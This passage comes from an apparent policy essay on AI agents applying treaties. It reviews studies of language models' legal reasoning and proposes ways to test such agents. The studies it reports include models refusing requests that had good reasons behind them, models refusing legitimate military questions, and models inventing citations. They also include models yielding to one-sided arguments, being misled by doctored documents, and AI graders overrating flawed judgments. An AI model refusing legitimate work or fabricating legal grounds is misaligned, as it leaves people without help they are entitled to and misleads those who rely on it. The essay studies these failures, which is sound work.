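| GPT-5.6 | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12 | 7 | 5 |
| Grok 4.6 | 13 | 10 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 43 | 15 | 28 |
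| Qwen3.8-27B | 58 | 19 | 39 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 84 | 26 | 58 |

When the commercial models got a case wrong, they usually chose the statute's default outcome. But they got only 6 to 16 percent of cases wrong, so the evidence for this tendency is weak, and Gemini's split of seven to five could easily be chance. The commercial models also made no more rigid mistakes than the downloadable models, with 7 to 15 each compared with 15 to 26. The commercial models' mistakes tend to favor the statute mainly because these models rarely invent legal grounds.

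One of the comparison systems is closer to a treaty-following agent. When the researchers gave Qwen a method for searching the legal materials, its mistakes on unsupported grounds fell from 39 to 2, but its rigid mistakes rose slightly, from 19 to 23. An agent with access to the whole treaty might similarly stop inventing law without getting better at recognizing when circumstances call for a different result. These figures come from one small model on one set of cases, so they are only a reason to test for the same effect with treaties.

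### Seeing the reason and refusing anyway

A model may also understand why a rule should give way and still refuse to help. For *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) had a language model write 1,290 requests for help getting around a rule, and sent them to 18 model versions from seven families. Some requests involved fair rules, for comparison. In the others there was a good reason not to comply: the authority was illegitimate, the rule was unjust or absurd, officials were applying it unfairly, or the person had a strong case for an exception. In one request, a journalist wanted to evade an authoritarian government's censorship.

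The models declined to help in 75.4 percent of the 19,430 responses where such a reason existed. This figure includes replies that offered sympathy or suggested a legal route but did not help the person do what they had asked about. The models declined about 96 percent of the time for fair rules with no such reason, so they made some distinction. Among the cases with a reason, they helped least, 22.7 percent of the time, when the rule was valid and the person had a good case for an exception. These cases most resemble the trawler with the dying sailor.

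In 56.5 percent of the refusals, the model had first discussed the reason against the rule. The true share is probably lower, because human reviewers found that the AI grader credited models with such discussion too often. Even so, a model's reasoning was a poor predictor of what it would do. An agent could explain well why the trawler should be let through and then turn it back, so parties that test an agent should score its action separately from its analysis.

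Caution explains part of the result, because a chatbot cannot check a stranger's story and some requests needed information that could be dangerous in other hands. But the models refused 59.6 percent of even the requests that a screening step had classed as safe. Grok 4, a more permissive model, helped in 58 percent of the cases with a good reason, but also in a third of those where the rule deserved obedience. The study kept only obvious injustices, and most arguments about a treaty's purpose are much less obvious.

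### From courtrooms and chats to treaties

None of these experiments involved a new technology or required a model to apply the Vienna rules. The war crimes appeal is the nearest to international law, but it depended on precedent, which most treaty terms lack. The criminal cases came from legal systems where judges are expressly instructed to weigh circumstances at sentencing. Few treaties contain such an instruction for the officials who carry them out. The chat requests came from people who wanted to evade someone else's rule, whereas a treaty-following agent applies a rule that its own government accepted and often has files it can use to check the facts.

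The agent's role may matter more than any of this. In the courtroom experiments, the models acted as neutral judges, but a treaty-following agent works for one of the parties. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes a study where five AI systems made 158,388 decisions about whether someone should break a contract for a more profitable deal when the other side could be fully compensated. In the baseline version, GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract every time, while Claude Opus 4.1 did so 3.9 percent of the time.

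GPT-5 applied the law formalistically and without error as a judge, but always favoured breach as an adviser. These results are consistent, because many American lawyers regard paying damages as an acceptable alternative to keeping a contract. International law, however, gives states no general right to buy their way out of a treaty. A government that read only the courtroom results could badly misjudge how the model would behave when advising a client.

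A fair test for treaties would put the agent in its real role and change one fact at a time. The tester could send a trawler into the bay once with a full hold of fish and once with a dying sailor. A second pair, the harmless glider and the destructive seabed robot, would test whether the agent widens a ban when the ban's purpose supports it. The agent may read the ban broadly, as models tended to do with rules in earlier work by He and colleagues. If models also rarely make exceptions, their mistakes under a prohibition will mostly be false refusals.

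### Keeping to the letter

Kieffaber (2025) bases the case for literal AI judging on predictability. This argument is even stronger for treaties, because a state can read the text its rival signed but not the rival's private view of its purpose. Exceptions are also easy to abuse. A government that controls what its agent sees can invent a sick sailor or a leaking tanker, but it gains nothing by doing so if the agent applies the text literally. If the literal text produces a bad result, the parties can amend it, so the decision stays with the states bound by it.

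Literal application is predictable only if the words have a clear literal meaning, and the phrase "currently consisting of" shows that they may not. Literal application also lets parties exploit the gaps in any under-inclusive rule, as with the fleet of 19-metre spy ships. An agent that ignores the treaty's purpose also misapplies it, unless the parties have agreed on a stricter method. Amending the treaty afterward would be too late to help the sailor.

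How literally an agent should apply a treaty depends on how much harm a wrong refusal would do and how easily the other side could detect a false excuse. Strict application makes sense in an arms control treaty, because delaying a weapons test for a month usually does little harm and a rival can seldom check the reasons given for going ahead. In a treaty that closes waters or borders, however, a refusal can kill people within hours, and the other side can often see for itself whether there is an emergency.

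Under treaties of that second kind, an agent could act without permission on exceptions written into the text, such as rescue. For other emergencies, it could need approval from a named official who would be accountable for the claim of necessity. In both cases, the agent would give the other state the ship's position and the reason for entering before it entered. The other state could then send a boat or a drone to check, so reporting an invented emergency would be much riskier for a government.

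## Errors of language models in legal reasoning

An AI agent's legal mistakes are harder for another state to detect than a government's false claims about facts. If a government falsely reports a leaking tanker, the other state can send a drone to check, but an agent can describe the ship and the emergency correctly and still misstate what the treaty requires. Researchers have documented many such legal mistakes in language models, mostly in domestic law. Some would lead an agent to refuse lawful actions or carry out unlawful ones. Others would make it inconsistent, so that it approves a plan one day and rejects the same plan the next. A better model could avoid some of these mistakes, but others occur in cases that also divide judges, where it is unclear whether the model is wrong.

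### Law that does not exist

In 2023 a court sanctioned New York lawyers for filing a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up, and in 2025 one of the largest American law firms had the same problem. Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman, in *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help*, think lawyers probably used ordinary chat windows in all such cases. A chat window shows one finished answer without showing how much the model's answers vary.

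Products that look up sources before answering have reduced the problem but not ended it. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) cites a study by Magesh and colleagues in which three commercial legal research tools, from Lexis, Westlaw and Practical Law, gave false or unsupported answers 17 to 33 percent of the time. A model can also cite a real case for something the court never held. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues, 2026) calls this misgrounding and credits the concept to Dahl and colleagues (2024).

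An agent that invents legal rules will miss a breach if the invented rule is an exception, and will refuse something lawful if it is a prohibition. The crudest inventions are easy to catch in treaties because the text is fixed and fairly short. A simple program can check that every article the agent cites exists and that every quotation matches. It can't easily check that the article supports the agent's point, and it helps little with subsequent practice, where an agent might rely on a diplomatic protest that nobody made.

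### Real sources, wrongly trusted

Looking up sources also makes an agent depend on whoever supplies them. Molfetta and colleagues wrote 1,127 multiple-choice questions about how one piece of European Union law affects another, for example whether a later regulation repeals an earlier one. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025, answered 70.5 percent correctly from memory and 97.5 percent when given the two relevant documents. The researchers then changed dates, jurisdictions or links between provisions in the documents so that they pointed to a wrong answer. Gemini's score fell to 14 percent, below the 25 percent expected from guessing, even though its instructions allowed it to disregard material that looked misleading.

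GPT-OSS 120B, a large open model from OpenAI, scored 13.4 percent with the altered documents, while the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B scored 31.8 percent. Molfetta and colleagues conclude that larger models use sources better but question them less. They also think law is especially vulnerable to misleading sources, since GPT-OSS 120B still got 55 percent of medical questions right with misleading material. But Gemini, the strongest model in the test, got only 19 percent of those questions right, so its weakness was not limited to law.

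Part of this result is weaker evidence against language models than it seems, because no human took the test and a lawyer given a doctored regulation would probably also apply it as written. Under a treaty, tampering is less of a danger in the certified text than in the patrol logs and legal memos that each government supplies. A government can doctor these files so that the model misses breaches, and a rival that gains access to them can cause the model to refuse wrongly.

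A model can also apply genuine law from the wrong date. China's Civil Code replaced a set of older statutes in 2021, but courts still apply the old statutes to many earlier events. In *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected almost 52,000 Chinese judgments and tested nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on samples of them. Each model had to pick the provisions that governed the case, and its score was the number of provisions that both it and the court picked, as a share of all those that either picked. Every model scored above 70 percent where the new Code applied and below 25 percent where the old law did. Depending on the model, 69 to 94 percent of the errors came from applying the Code where an older statute governed.

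The models could nearly always identify which statute a provision came from, and they answered more than 80 percent of abstract questions about retroactivity correctly, but they often failed to apply the law. Letting them reason for longer rarely helped. A short reminder to consider when the events happened and whether the law applied to them retroactively raised GPT-5.4's score from 24 to 42 percent, Gemini's from about 14 to 47 percent, and Claude Opus 4.6's from only 1 to 11 percent.

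Under a treaty, an agent could make this error by applying an amendment that its own state never accepted. It would then refuse too much if the amendment tightened the rules, as with Japan and the whale sanctuary, and too little if the amendment loosened them. The parties could remove much of the problem by keeping a register of which version binds which state from which day. But Huang and colleagues point out that searching by date is not enough, because somebody must first decide which event counts. For example, a glider may be launched before an amendment and drift into the bay after it.

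### The same question, twenty times

In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) tested whether language models give consistent answers to the same legal question. They took 500 decisions of American federal appeals courts in which one judge had dissented, and had a model summarise the facts and each side's best arguments, with the names changed. They then asked three leading models of 2024 each question 20 times, in identical words and with the randomness setting at zero.

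Claude 3.5 gave inconsistent answers about who should win on 10.6 percent of the questions, GPT-4o on 43 percent and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4 percent. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model whose randomness users cannot switch off, did so on 14 of 50. Nobody outside the companies can be sure why. One possibility is that different machines round numbers in a different order, and a tiny early difference grows into a different verdict.

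If a model gives different answers to the same question, it will apply a refusal rule inconsistently, and an official whose plan is refused may get it approved by resubmitting it unchanged. The parties can easily prevent this by making the first answer binding or by taking the majority answer from many runs, but neither method makes the answer correct. On these questions, GPT-4o agreed with the actual court 54 percent of the time, Claude 53 percent and Gemini 46 percent.

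One would expect scores this close to chance on questions that split the judges. A legal expert who read pairs of contradictory answers found no unsound analysis in any of them. The model had given the competing interests different weight in each answer. Human judges disagree with each other on such cases, but the fair comparison would be how often one judge would give a different answer if asked again, which the study could not show.

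Later models appear more consistent. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) tested models on 15 cases that had split appeal courts, at first without giving them any arguments. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave its usual answer 97 percent of the time, GPT-5.1 93 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro 92 percent. The cases and the measure differ from those of Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

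### Chatbots as dictionaries

American judges often ask how an ordinary speaker would understand a legal word, and the Vienna rules also start from ordinary meaning. In 2024 Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge, considered whether installing an in-ground trampoline was "landscaping" under an insurance policy. Dictionaries did not help much, so Newsom asked chatbots. In a separate opinion, Newsom suggested that courts might consider doing the same, since the models learn from every sort of writing, from dissertations to gossip magazines. The law professors Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman had already argued that models were good enough at interpretation for many contract disputes.

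Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein, in *Generative Misinterpretation*, reply that asking a language model what a legal term means must be shown to be reliable and to measure meaning at all. Small changes to the question or the settings can reverse the answer. Even a huge, well-run survey of people who eat breakfast cereal would reveal only what they believe about the temperature of the sun, not the temperature itself. Pruss and Allen (2025), in *Against AI Jurisprudence*, go further, arguing that applying a legal term always involves a value judgement, so data about usage can't settle whether the term applies. They add that the people whose words trained the model were never given democratic authority over the law.

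That last objection is weaker for treaties, because two states could agree to let a named model supply the ordinary meaning of a word. Their consent would give its answers an authority that no litigant in an American court has given them. The reliability gap and the value judgement would remain, and the point about value judgement is close to what Hart said about the penumbra. Ordinary people in the two countries may also speak different languages.

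*Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on 138 invented insurance disputes that more than 1,300 Americans had already judged. Each model received each dispute in nine wordings. Some wordings swapped "yes or no" for "no or yes", and others asked whether the model agreed that the customer was not covered. In 2,061 of the 2,070 pairings of a model with a dispute, at least one wording produced a different verdict from the rest. When asked the plain yes-or-no question, three models each gave the same verdict on all 138 disputes.

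GPT-4 did best. At least seven of its nine answers agreed in 125 of the disputes, but all nine agreed in only five. With the most favourable wording and a threshold tuned to the human answers, it predicted the majority's view 83 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent for always answering "covered". One of its wrong predictions concerned an artist whose bathtub, full of paint for dipping sculptures, cracked and leaked through the floor. The policy covered water escaping from an "internal source". GPT-4 strongly favoured paying the claim, but only 17 percent of people favoured paying it.

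Several aspects of the study weaken these findings. The researchers chose models with little training beyond pretraining because they wanted to test the claim that training on a vast amount of text is enough. The models had to answer immediately, without reasoning. One of the nine wordings was a double negative that also confuses people, and the human participants saw only one version of each question. A 2026 agent that reasons before answering should do a good deal better, but the study doesn't show how much better.

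When the question to Llama 70B changed from whether it agreed that the customer was covered to whether it agreed that the customer was not covered, the share of "covered" verdicts shifted by 46 percentage points, and the model mostly agreed with the negative statement. An official who asks an agent to agree that a plan is lawful therefore makes it more likely that the agent will miss a breach. The treaty could fix the wording of the legal check and require the agent to answer both "is this lawful?" and "is this a breach?". Contradictory answers would count as doubt, which would cause some false refusals.

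### Yielding to argument

Officials will also argue with an agent that refuses. A good judge has to be open to persuasion without deciding every case for the better advocate, and Suttle and Lillis tested how models manage this. Four models acted as advocates and wrote 1,200 short arguments for the two sides of their 15 cases, which came from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Twenty other set-ups acted as judges, some of them the same model with different amounts of time to reason. Each advocate was assigned to a side at random, so it would win half the time if the judge ignored advocacy. Against the weakest advocate, the strongest won between 63 and 90 percent of cases, depending on the judge.

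In further trials, the researchers reversed the order of the two sides. They also gave the judge an argument only for the side it had originally rejected, sometimes with a record of its earlier answer. The table shows how often the verdict changed.

| Judge | Order of the sides reversed | One-sided argument | One-sided argument, with its own earlier answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11% | 7% | 10% |
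| GPT-5.1 | 17% | 17% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18% | 11% | 55% |
| DeepSeek 3.1, reasoning | 24% | 74% | 46% |
| Magistral Small | 38% | 86% | 92% |
| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 58% | 82% | 77% |

The one-sided trials most resemble the ordinary work of a treaty-following agent, which hears from its own government but not from the neighbouring state. When a model gives way in these trials, it mostly misses breaches. The large commercial models resisted fairly well, with one odd exception. Claude Sonnet 4.5 seldom gave way when it saw only the one-sided argument, but it reversed its decision in more than half the trials when it could also see that it had first decided the other way. The same situation arises when an official replies to a refusal in the same conversation. With Claude, it would be safer to start a fresh check that includes the official's argument, while GPT-5.1 was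 slightly firmer when it could see its earlier answer. Having another model argue for the absent state would help with either, although the state with the better advocate would still have an advantage.

The study did not test human judges, so it is hard to say how much yielding to argument is too much. It asked two law graduates which of two arguments was more likely to persuade a judge, and they agreed on 100 of 180 pairs, barely more than chance. Both graduates rated GPT-5.1's arguments highest, as the models did. But the models consistently rated GPT-4o the least persuasive advocate and neither graduate did, so the models were reacting to something the graduates did not value.

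The kind of argument may also affect the outcome. Submissions that rested mainly on the text of the law won more often than those that rested on its purpose. That would fit the formalism seen in the courtroom experiments, but Suttle and Lillis warn that advocates may turn to purpose when they have no stronger argument. If models do favor textual arguments, a government whose case depends on a treaty's wording has an advantage before its agent that Article 31 does not give it.

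### A judgment that looks right

Poland's National Appeal Chamber decides disputes over public contracts. Candidates to become its members need at least five years' experience and must pass a knowledge test and write a judgment in two hours. In 2025 Karp and colleagues gave three language models the same exam under the same time limits, and the official examiners marked the results. Unlike the human candidates, the models could search statutes, commentary and past rulings.

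GPT-4.1 scored 74 percent on the knowledge test, and Bielik, a small Polish model, scored 70 percent. Claude Sonnet 4 ran out of time with 20 of the 50 questions unanswered. The examiners had expected anyone with access to the law to score more than 90 percent. The written judgment required 50 of 100 points to pass, and GPT-4.1 got 37, Claude 30 and Bielik 8. All three got zero of the 30 points for their use of legal provisions. The faults included citing an article that does not exist, and part of GPT-4.1's judgment solved a problem that was not in the case.

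GPT-4.1's text looked so professional that the examiners at first took it for sound work. The researchers also had GPT-4o mark the three judgments against the official criteria and a correct legal analysis. It gave them 88, 90 and 85, including 28 of 30 points for legal provisions each time. It hardly distinguished the best judgment from one that the examiners thought deserved disqualification.

Bad reasoning of this kind can cause both false refusals and missed breaches, and polished writing makes these errors harder to catch. A government lawyer with 50 files to clear may approve a plan because the memo reads well, and a second model may approve it for the same reason. In 2025, access to sources was not enough to prevent such reasoning. Search had raised GPT-4.1's knowledge score from 78 to 88 percent on past papers, but it added only two points on the new paper, and the model still could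 not write an acceptable judgment on the merits of an appeal. It did extract dates, fees and deadlines from 101 earlier cases with about 98 percent accuracy, so it could reliably establish that an appeal was late.

### Have better models overtaken these results?

Every model in these studies has a successor, and several were already old when tested, which is a serious reason not to read the scores as a description of today's agents. Newer models make fewer errors of knowledge. *IslamicLegalBench* (2026), a test covering 1,200 years of Islamic legal traditions, found GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 correct on 65 to 68 percent of tasks, and smaller open models on less than 37 percent. In the car-accident experiment, GPT-5 made no legal errors. Larger models were also much harder to sway with a one-sided argument.

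A weakness can even disappear while researchers are writing it up. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) set out to show that leading models fail when a rule has exceptions to its exceptions. The paper had to withdraw one result after a logged repeat gave 11 correct answers out of 11, and several other findings did not recur when the same questions were asked six weeks later. This supports the objection, but it also creates a problem for treaty parties, because an agent that passes inspection in March may behave differently in May if its developer has updated the model. The parties would have to freeze the version they tested or test every update.

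The objection is weaker where errors did not shrink with capability. Larger models deferred more to doctored documents, and leading models of early 2026 still habitually applied the newest law, even when they had more time to think. Both errors look more like habits than gaps in knowledge. A developer who knows about a habit can probably train it away, but making models more capable won't necessarily remove it.

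*LexGenius* (2025) compared twelve models with legal experts and found the models weakest on tasks that required value judgements and trade-offs in context. Lack of skill surely explains some of that gap, but on questions of value a lower score may partly reflect disagreement with the chosen experts.

Greater capability can also make the law look more settled than it is. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a statistically clear preference for one side in 13 of the 15 cases in the persuasion study, although all 15 had divided an appeal court. Officials who see the same confident answer each time have no reason to suspect that competent lawyers would disagree. Inconsistent answers are not a reliable sign of an open question either. All 500 of Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's cases had divided judges, but all three models answered inconsistently in only 24, about twice as many as chance would produce. Most of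 the inconsistency was limited to one model.

Models can also fail to recognize when none of the available answers is right. When Molfetta and colleagues took ordinary law exam questions and replaced the correct option with a statement that none of the options was correct, Gemini 2.5 Flash's average score fell from 87 to 52 percent. Similarly, an agent that has listed three readings of "vessel" may choose the best one when it should report that none fits the glider.

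Testers need lawyers' answers before they can tell an error from an open question. They could put each case to a panel of lawyers from both states. Where the panel agrees, a different answer from the agent counts as a false refusal or a missed breach. Where the panel splits, testers can still check whether the agent answers consistently and whether it favours its own government. An agent that sided with its own government in nine out of ten split cases would be biased, even if a lawyer could defend each answer.

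## Tests of language models on treaty law

Posner and Saran gave GPT-4o a war crimes appeal, and several other studies test language models on international law, including the laws of war, human rights and customary law. How much each reveals about open texture depends on whether the facts were new to the model and whether competent lawyers would have disagreed about the answer.

### Refusing obvious war crimes

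Mavi, Găitan and Coronado (2025), in *From Rogue to Safe AI*, tested whether eight models would refuse requests to break the laws of war. They started from 161 customary rules that the International Committee of the Red Cross published in 2005, many of which also appear in treaties such as the Geneva Conventions. They wrote 322 short requests for help in breaking those rules, including one about how to disguise soldiers as civilians and one about whether guards could flog prisoners to deter others. A majority vote of three language models determined whether each reply was a refusal and whether it gave a reason.

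The researchers repeated the test with an added instruction, in which they listed acts that humanitarian and human rights law forbid and told the model to mention the law when relevant. The table converts the published refusal rates into numbers of prompts.

| Model | Prompts it failed to refuse, out of 322 | Refused and gave a reason | The same, with the added instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0 | 25% | 98% |
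| ChatGPT o3-mini | 3 | 8% | 32% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4 | 80% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 4 | 36% | 92% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 16 | 56% | 88% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 21 | 74% | 86% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 22 | 35% | 59% |
| Mistral Large | 36 | 70% | 93% |

Seven of the eight models refused more than 90 percent of the prompts. But Mavi and colleagues deliberately chose unmistakable violations, so the test covers only the core of each rule. The prompts also described long-familiar abuses, such as flogging prisoners, rather than new situations.

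A model can also pass this test without knowing the laws of war, because its developer has trained it to avoid helping with violence in general. When asked about flogging, Claude 3.7 Sonnet cited the US Constitution and the United Nations Convention Against Torture, and Gemini cited a human rights treaty. Neither mentioned the laws of war, but their answers were still right because all these bodies of law forbid flogging prisoners. But the laws of war also let soldiers attack enemy troops who have not surrendered, which human rights law on its own would rarely allow. An agent that applied the wrong body of law could therefore refuse many lawful orders.

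Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused every unlawful prompt but answered only 65.5 percent of the harmless ones, which included questions about how to obey the same rules. With the added instruction, a short statement of the law, it answered 94.4 percent of the harmless prompts and still refused nearly all the unlawful ones. This is encouraging for the plan to give agents a treaty's text.

The models did less well when a prompt described the violation in technical terms. One prompt asked for a drone program that would find hospitals and then call a function named "launch_missile". The models objected, but some still returned part of the code. If an agent runs its own code, a violation could be missed when the agent objects but still writes working code.

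Later tests have used questions from ordinary military work. In *ARMOR 2025* (2026), 20 models averaged between 81 and 95 percent on questions about military rules, and no model refused more than 1.7 percent of them. The few refusals tended to concern the most serious matters, such as when troops may open fire and how they must treat detainees. By contrast, *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026) reports that one model rejected 98.2 percent of a set of legitimate questions written by American veterans. Refusal rates evidently depend heavily on the model and on how testers choose and phrase their questions, so a treaty partner can learn little from a single figure.

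### Predicting the European Court of Human Rights

The European Court of Human Rights decides whether states have broken the European Convention on Human Rights. Article 10 of the convention protects freedom of expression but allows restrictions that are "necessary in a democratic society" for aims such as public safety. This standard has a large penumbra, and the court has applied it for decades.

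In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.4 to predict the outcomes of recent Article 10 cases and explain its predictions. For each case, the model received about 5,000 words of facts and national law from the court's judgment and a list of the precedents the judges cited. It did not see the judges' reasoning or decision.

The court normally decides an Article 10 case in four steps. It asks whether the state interfered with expression, whether the law provided for the interference, whether the interference served a legitimate aim, and whether it was necessary. The researchers compared three prompts that gave the model different amounts of help with these steps. Three senior law students then rated how comprehensive the model's reasoning was compared with the court's. The table covers the 22 cases they rated.

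| Prompt | Help with the method | Average rating, out of 5 | Correct predictions, out of 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | None | 3.95 | 18 |
| Expert | The four steps, described by a legal expert | 4.45 | 17 |
| Guide | The court's official guide to Article 10, from which the model first worked out the steps itself | 4.22 | 17 |

The court found a violation in 17 of the 22 cases, so always answering "violation" would have matched or nearly matched the model's performance. A refusal rule based on that answer would block every breach, but also all five restrictions that the court allowed.

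Higher-rated reasoning did not bring better predictions. The average rating was 4.27 for correct predictions and 4.20 for wrong ones, and the correlation between rating and correctness was only 0.08. One reason may be that GPT-5.4 already knew the method, since it covered 96 percent of the steps even with the plain prompt. The expert's instructions made it more thorough but could not settle how much a particular restriction mattered, and the students found it weakest at deciding whether a restriction was necessary.

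In *Tergek v. Türkiye*, a case about printouts and photocopies sent to a prisoner, the court accepted that prison staff could not reasonably check large numbers of photocopies for hidden messages. It found the restriction proportionate. The model missed this practical point. It also gave weight to a Turkish court's finding that the restriction was unlawful, although Türkiye's Constitutional Court had overturned that finding. However, the judges knew from the parties' submissions that nobody disputed the restriction's legal basis, and the model did not have this information.

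The study is too small to show that better reasoning never helps. Seventeen correct predictions out of 22 are compatible with a true accuracy from about 57 to 90 percent. Most ratings were also close to the top of the scale, which makes a link with accuracy hard to detect. The students usually gave scores within a point of each other, but their exact scores matched little more often than expected by chance.

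Raina and colleagues also had three language models rate the same reasoning. The models agreed with one another much more than the students did, but their ratings correlated only weakly with the students' average, between 0.16 and 0.33. Two states that relied on AI systems to grade their agents could therefore mistake a tendency the graders share for legal quality.

The court published all of these judgments in or after April 2025, but GPT-5.4's training data ran to the end of August that year and could have included about half of them. Although the events were fairly recent, the legal question was old, and most states have no comparable body of rulings for the treaties their agents would apply. The model was also given the facts as the judges wrote them up after hearing both sides, whereas an agent would have to establish the facts itself.

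### Arguing a case that nobody has decided

In the Philip C. Jessup International Law Moot Court Competition, teams of law students argue a fictional dispute between states. Each team writes two memorials, or written arguments, one for the state bringing the case and one for the state defending it. Gemini 2.0 and GPT-4o wrote ten memorials with minimal human help, and the organisers let Charlotin and Ridi add them to the anonymous submissions without telling the judges.

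In Charlotin and Ridi (2025), *GenAI as an International Lawyer*, the AI memorials consistently received average to superior scores, and some judges gave nearly perfect ratings. ILSA, the student association that runs the competition, has judges give each memorial five marks between 10 and 20, with 15 as the average, so an average memorial scores 75 out of 100. The best team in ILSA's *2025 White & Case International Rounds Final Memorial Scores* (2025), from the University of San Carlos in the Philippines, averaged about 90 across its two memorials.

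The judges' comments were more critical than their marks, noting factual mistakes, invented citations and superficial legal analysis. The scoring system allows this because the five marks count equally, so a memorial that gets the lowest possible mark for one component and 18 for each of the others still scores 82. Moot court judges can reasonably reward a good argument despite a bad citation, but a government that acts on that argument may break a treaty.

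Of all these studies, the Jessup experiment comes closest to testing open texture. The dispute was invented, so no court had decided it, and a moot problem has to leave both sides something to argue. But Charlotin and Ridi tested advocacy, which doesn't require choosing a side, as a treaty-following agent must. A model that can write a superior memorial for either state can also write a persuasive memo in favour of whatever its government wants to do. The experiment supports using models to draft the arguments for both sides, provided somebody checks the citations.

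### Describing the method without using it

To show that a rule of customary law exists, a lawyer needs evidence that states generally follow it and believe they must. In *Large Language Models and International Law*, Deeks and Hollis (2025) asked ChatGPT and Meta AI about several such rules and checked some of the sources the models gave.

Both models handled the settled questions well. They correctly answered that customary law forbids torture, that it does not yet forbid the death penalty, and that it does not give states a territorial sea of 15 nautical miles. ChatGPT could also describe the practice of states that lawyers often overlook, such as Nigeria's 2017 law against torture. The questioning took less than 40 minutes and produced more than 40 pages of answers.

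ChatGPT and Meta AI failed to support some of their answers when Deeks and Hollis asked for evidence. ChatGPT had listed Australia among the states that objected to Peru's claim to a territorial sea of 200 nautical miles. Asked for proof, it gave sources about Australia's own 12-mile limit, and when pressed, it responded that it had no evidence of an objection. It also listed ten states in Africa, Asia and Latin America as accepting responsibility for armed groups they control. Its only source for this list was a report on equal treatment of gay, bisexual and transgender people in Africa, which contained no evidence of any of those states' views on the question. Meta AI cited an opinion of the International Court of Justice that does not exist.

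When the researchers asked ChatGPT how it decided whether a rule was customary, it described the textbook method of examining states' practice and beliefs. In a separate conversation about how it worked technically, it replied that it predicted likely words and did not independently evaluate evidence. Neither description proves much, because a model's account of its own workings is also generated text. The sources are better evidence, since anyone who had examined Australia's practice would have noticed that the objection was missing. Deeks and Hollis add that critics have long accused judges and scholars of skipping the same examination.

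Mistakes about subsequent practice under a treaty could lead an agent to refuse too much or too little. An agent that invents a neighbouring state's protest may refuse something both states accept, and one that overlooks a real protest may treat a disputed act as lawful. Newer agents can search for documents and read them before answering, which should catch many false citations.

The researchers also asked ChatGPT about two treaty terms that courts had already interpreted. The first was "national origin" in the convention against racial discrimination. ChatGPT answered, as the majority of the International Court of Justice had held, that the term does not cover a person's current nationality, though it did not cite the case. The second was "accident" in the Warsaw Convention, a treaty on airlines' liability. The US Supreme Court had held that an accident can include a flight attendant's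 refusal to help a sick passenger. ChatGPT answered that neither ordinary people nor the treaty's parties would have understood the word that way. This answer failed to predict the American ruling, but it was not clearly a misreading of the treaty, because English and Australian courts had held that an airline's mere failure to act was not an accident. Both disputes were old enough that ChatGPT's training data could have included them, so neither tests how it handles a new one.

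Deeks and Hollis found ChatGPT more useful for drafting. They asked it for a treaty to keep AI out of the command of nuclear weapons and thought the result was a credible first draft. When they showed it the same text a few days later, without asking for criticism, it suggested a clearer definition of "direct human control", the phrase two governments would be most likely to dispute. Such suggestions could help negotiators, although finding an unclear term is much easier than applying one.

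### Finding cases that are still open

None of these studies scored models' verdicts under an arms control, trade or law of the sea treaty. Developers have little reason to run such tests on their own. Shoker and Dorsey (2026), in *Testing the Limits*, observe that AI companies largely set their own safety standards and do not test models on international law before selling them. States that want agents to follow treaties would therefore have to build such a test, starting with cases that no court has decided and that are not in any model's training data.

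Court cases are an obvious source of tests, but Raina and colleagues point out that the surest way to find judgments a model has not seen is to test an older model. Testers could avoid this problem by using pending cases and recording an agent's answer before the judges rule, so that the agent could not be remembering the judgment. If it worked from the parties' own accounts of the facts, it would also have to deal with conflicting evidence. Other researchers have already forecast the outcomes of pending applications to the European Court of Human Rights.

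Most treaties have too few pending cases for a reliable test of an agent. Suppose always giving the same answer is right 77 percent of the time, as in the human rights study, and an agent's true accuracy is 87 percent. Testers would need about 120 cases to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. At the International Court of Justice's historical rate of about two new disputes a year, collecting that many would take about 60 years.

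Testers will therefore have to invent most of the cases, as the Jessup organisers do every year. They could base some on technology that appeared after the agent's training ended, so that the treaty's drafters could not have considered it and the training text does not cover it. They should also include clear breaches and clearly lawful acts. An agent that gets those wrong has not learned the treaty, so its answers to the harder questions are not worth studying.

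The cases must stay secret until the test, because a government could otherwise train its agent on the answers. Each state could write half of the cases and deposit them with a neutral body. After the test, the agent's developer may have a record of the questions, so the states would need new cases to test the agent's next version.

### Scoring against lawyers who disagree

An open case has no agreed correct answer, but disagreement among a panel of lawyers can serve as a baseline. For example, 20 lawyers could decide each case separately, with some from each of the two states in the dispute and the rest from elsewhere. If the lawyers from each state mostly support their own side, the disagreement probably reflects national interests. If lawyers within each group disagree, the treaty is more likely to be unclear.

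The lawyers could then read one another's reasons and vote again. Some disagreements would disappear because one lawyer had noticed a clause that others had missed. Those that remained would be better candidates for open texture. At two hours per case, 20 lawyers reviewing 120 cases each would need 4,800 hours, or about 600 working days. That would be a large expense for an academic study, but a small one for two governments about to give thousands of agents access to each other's networks.

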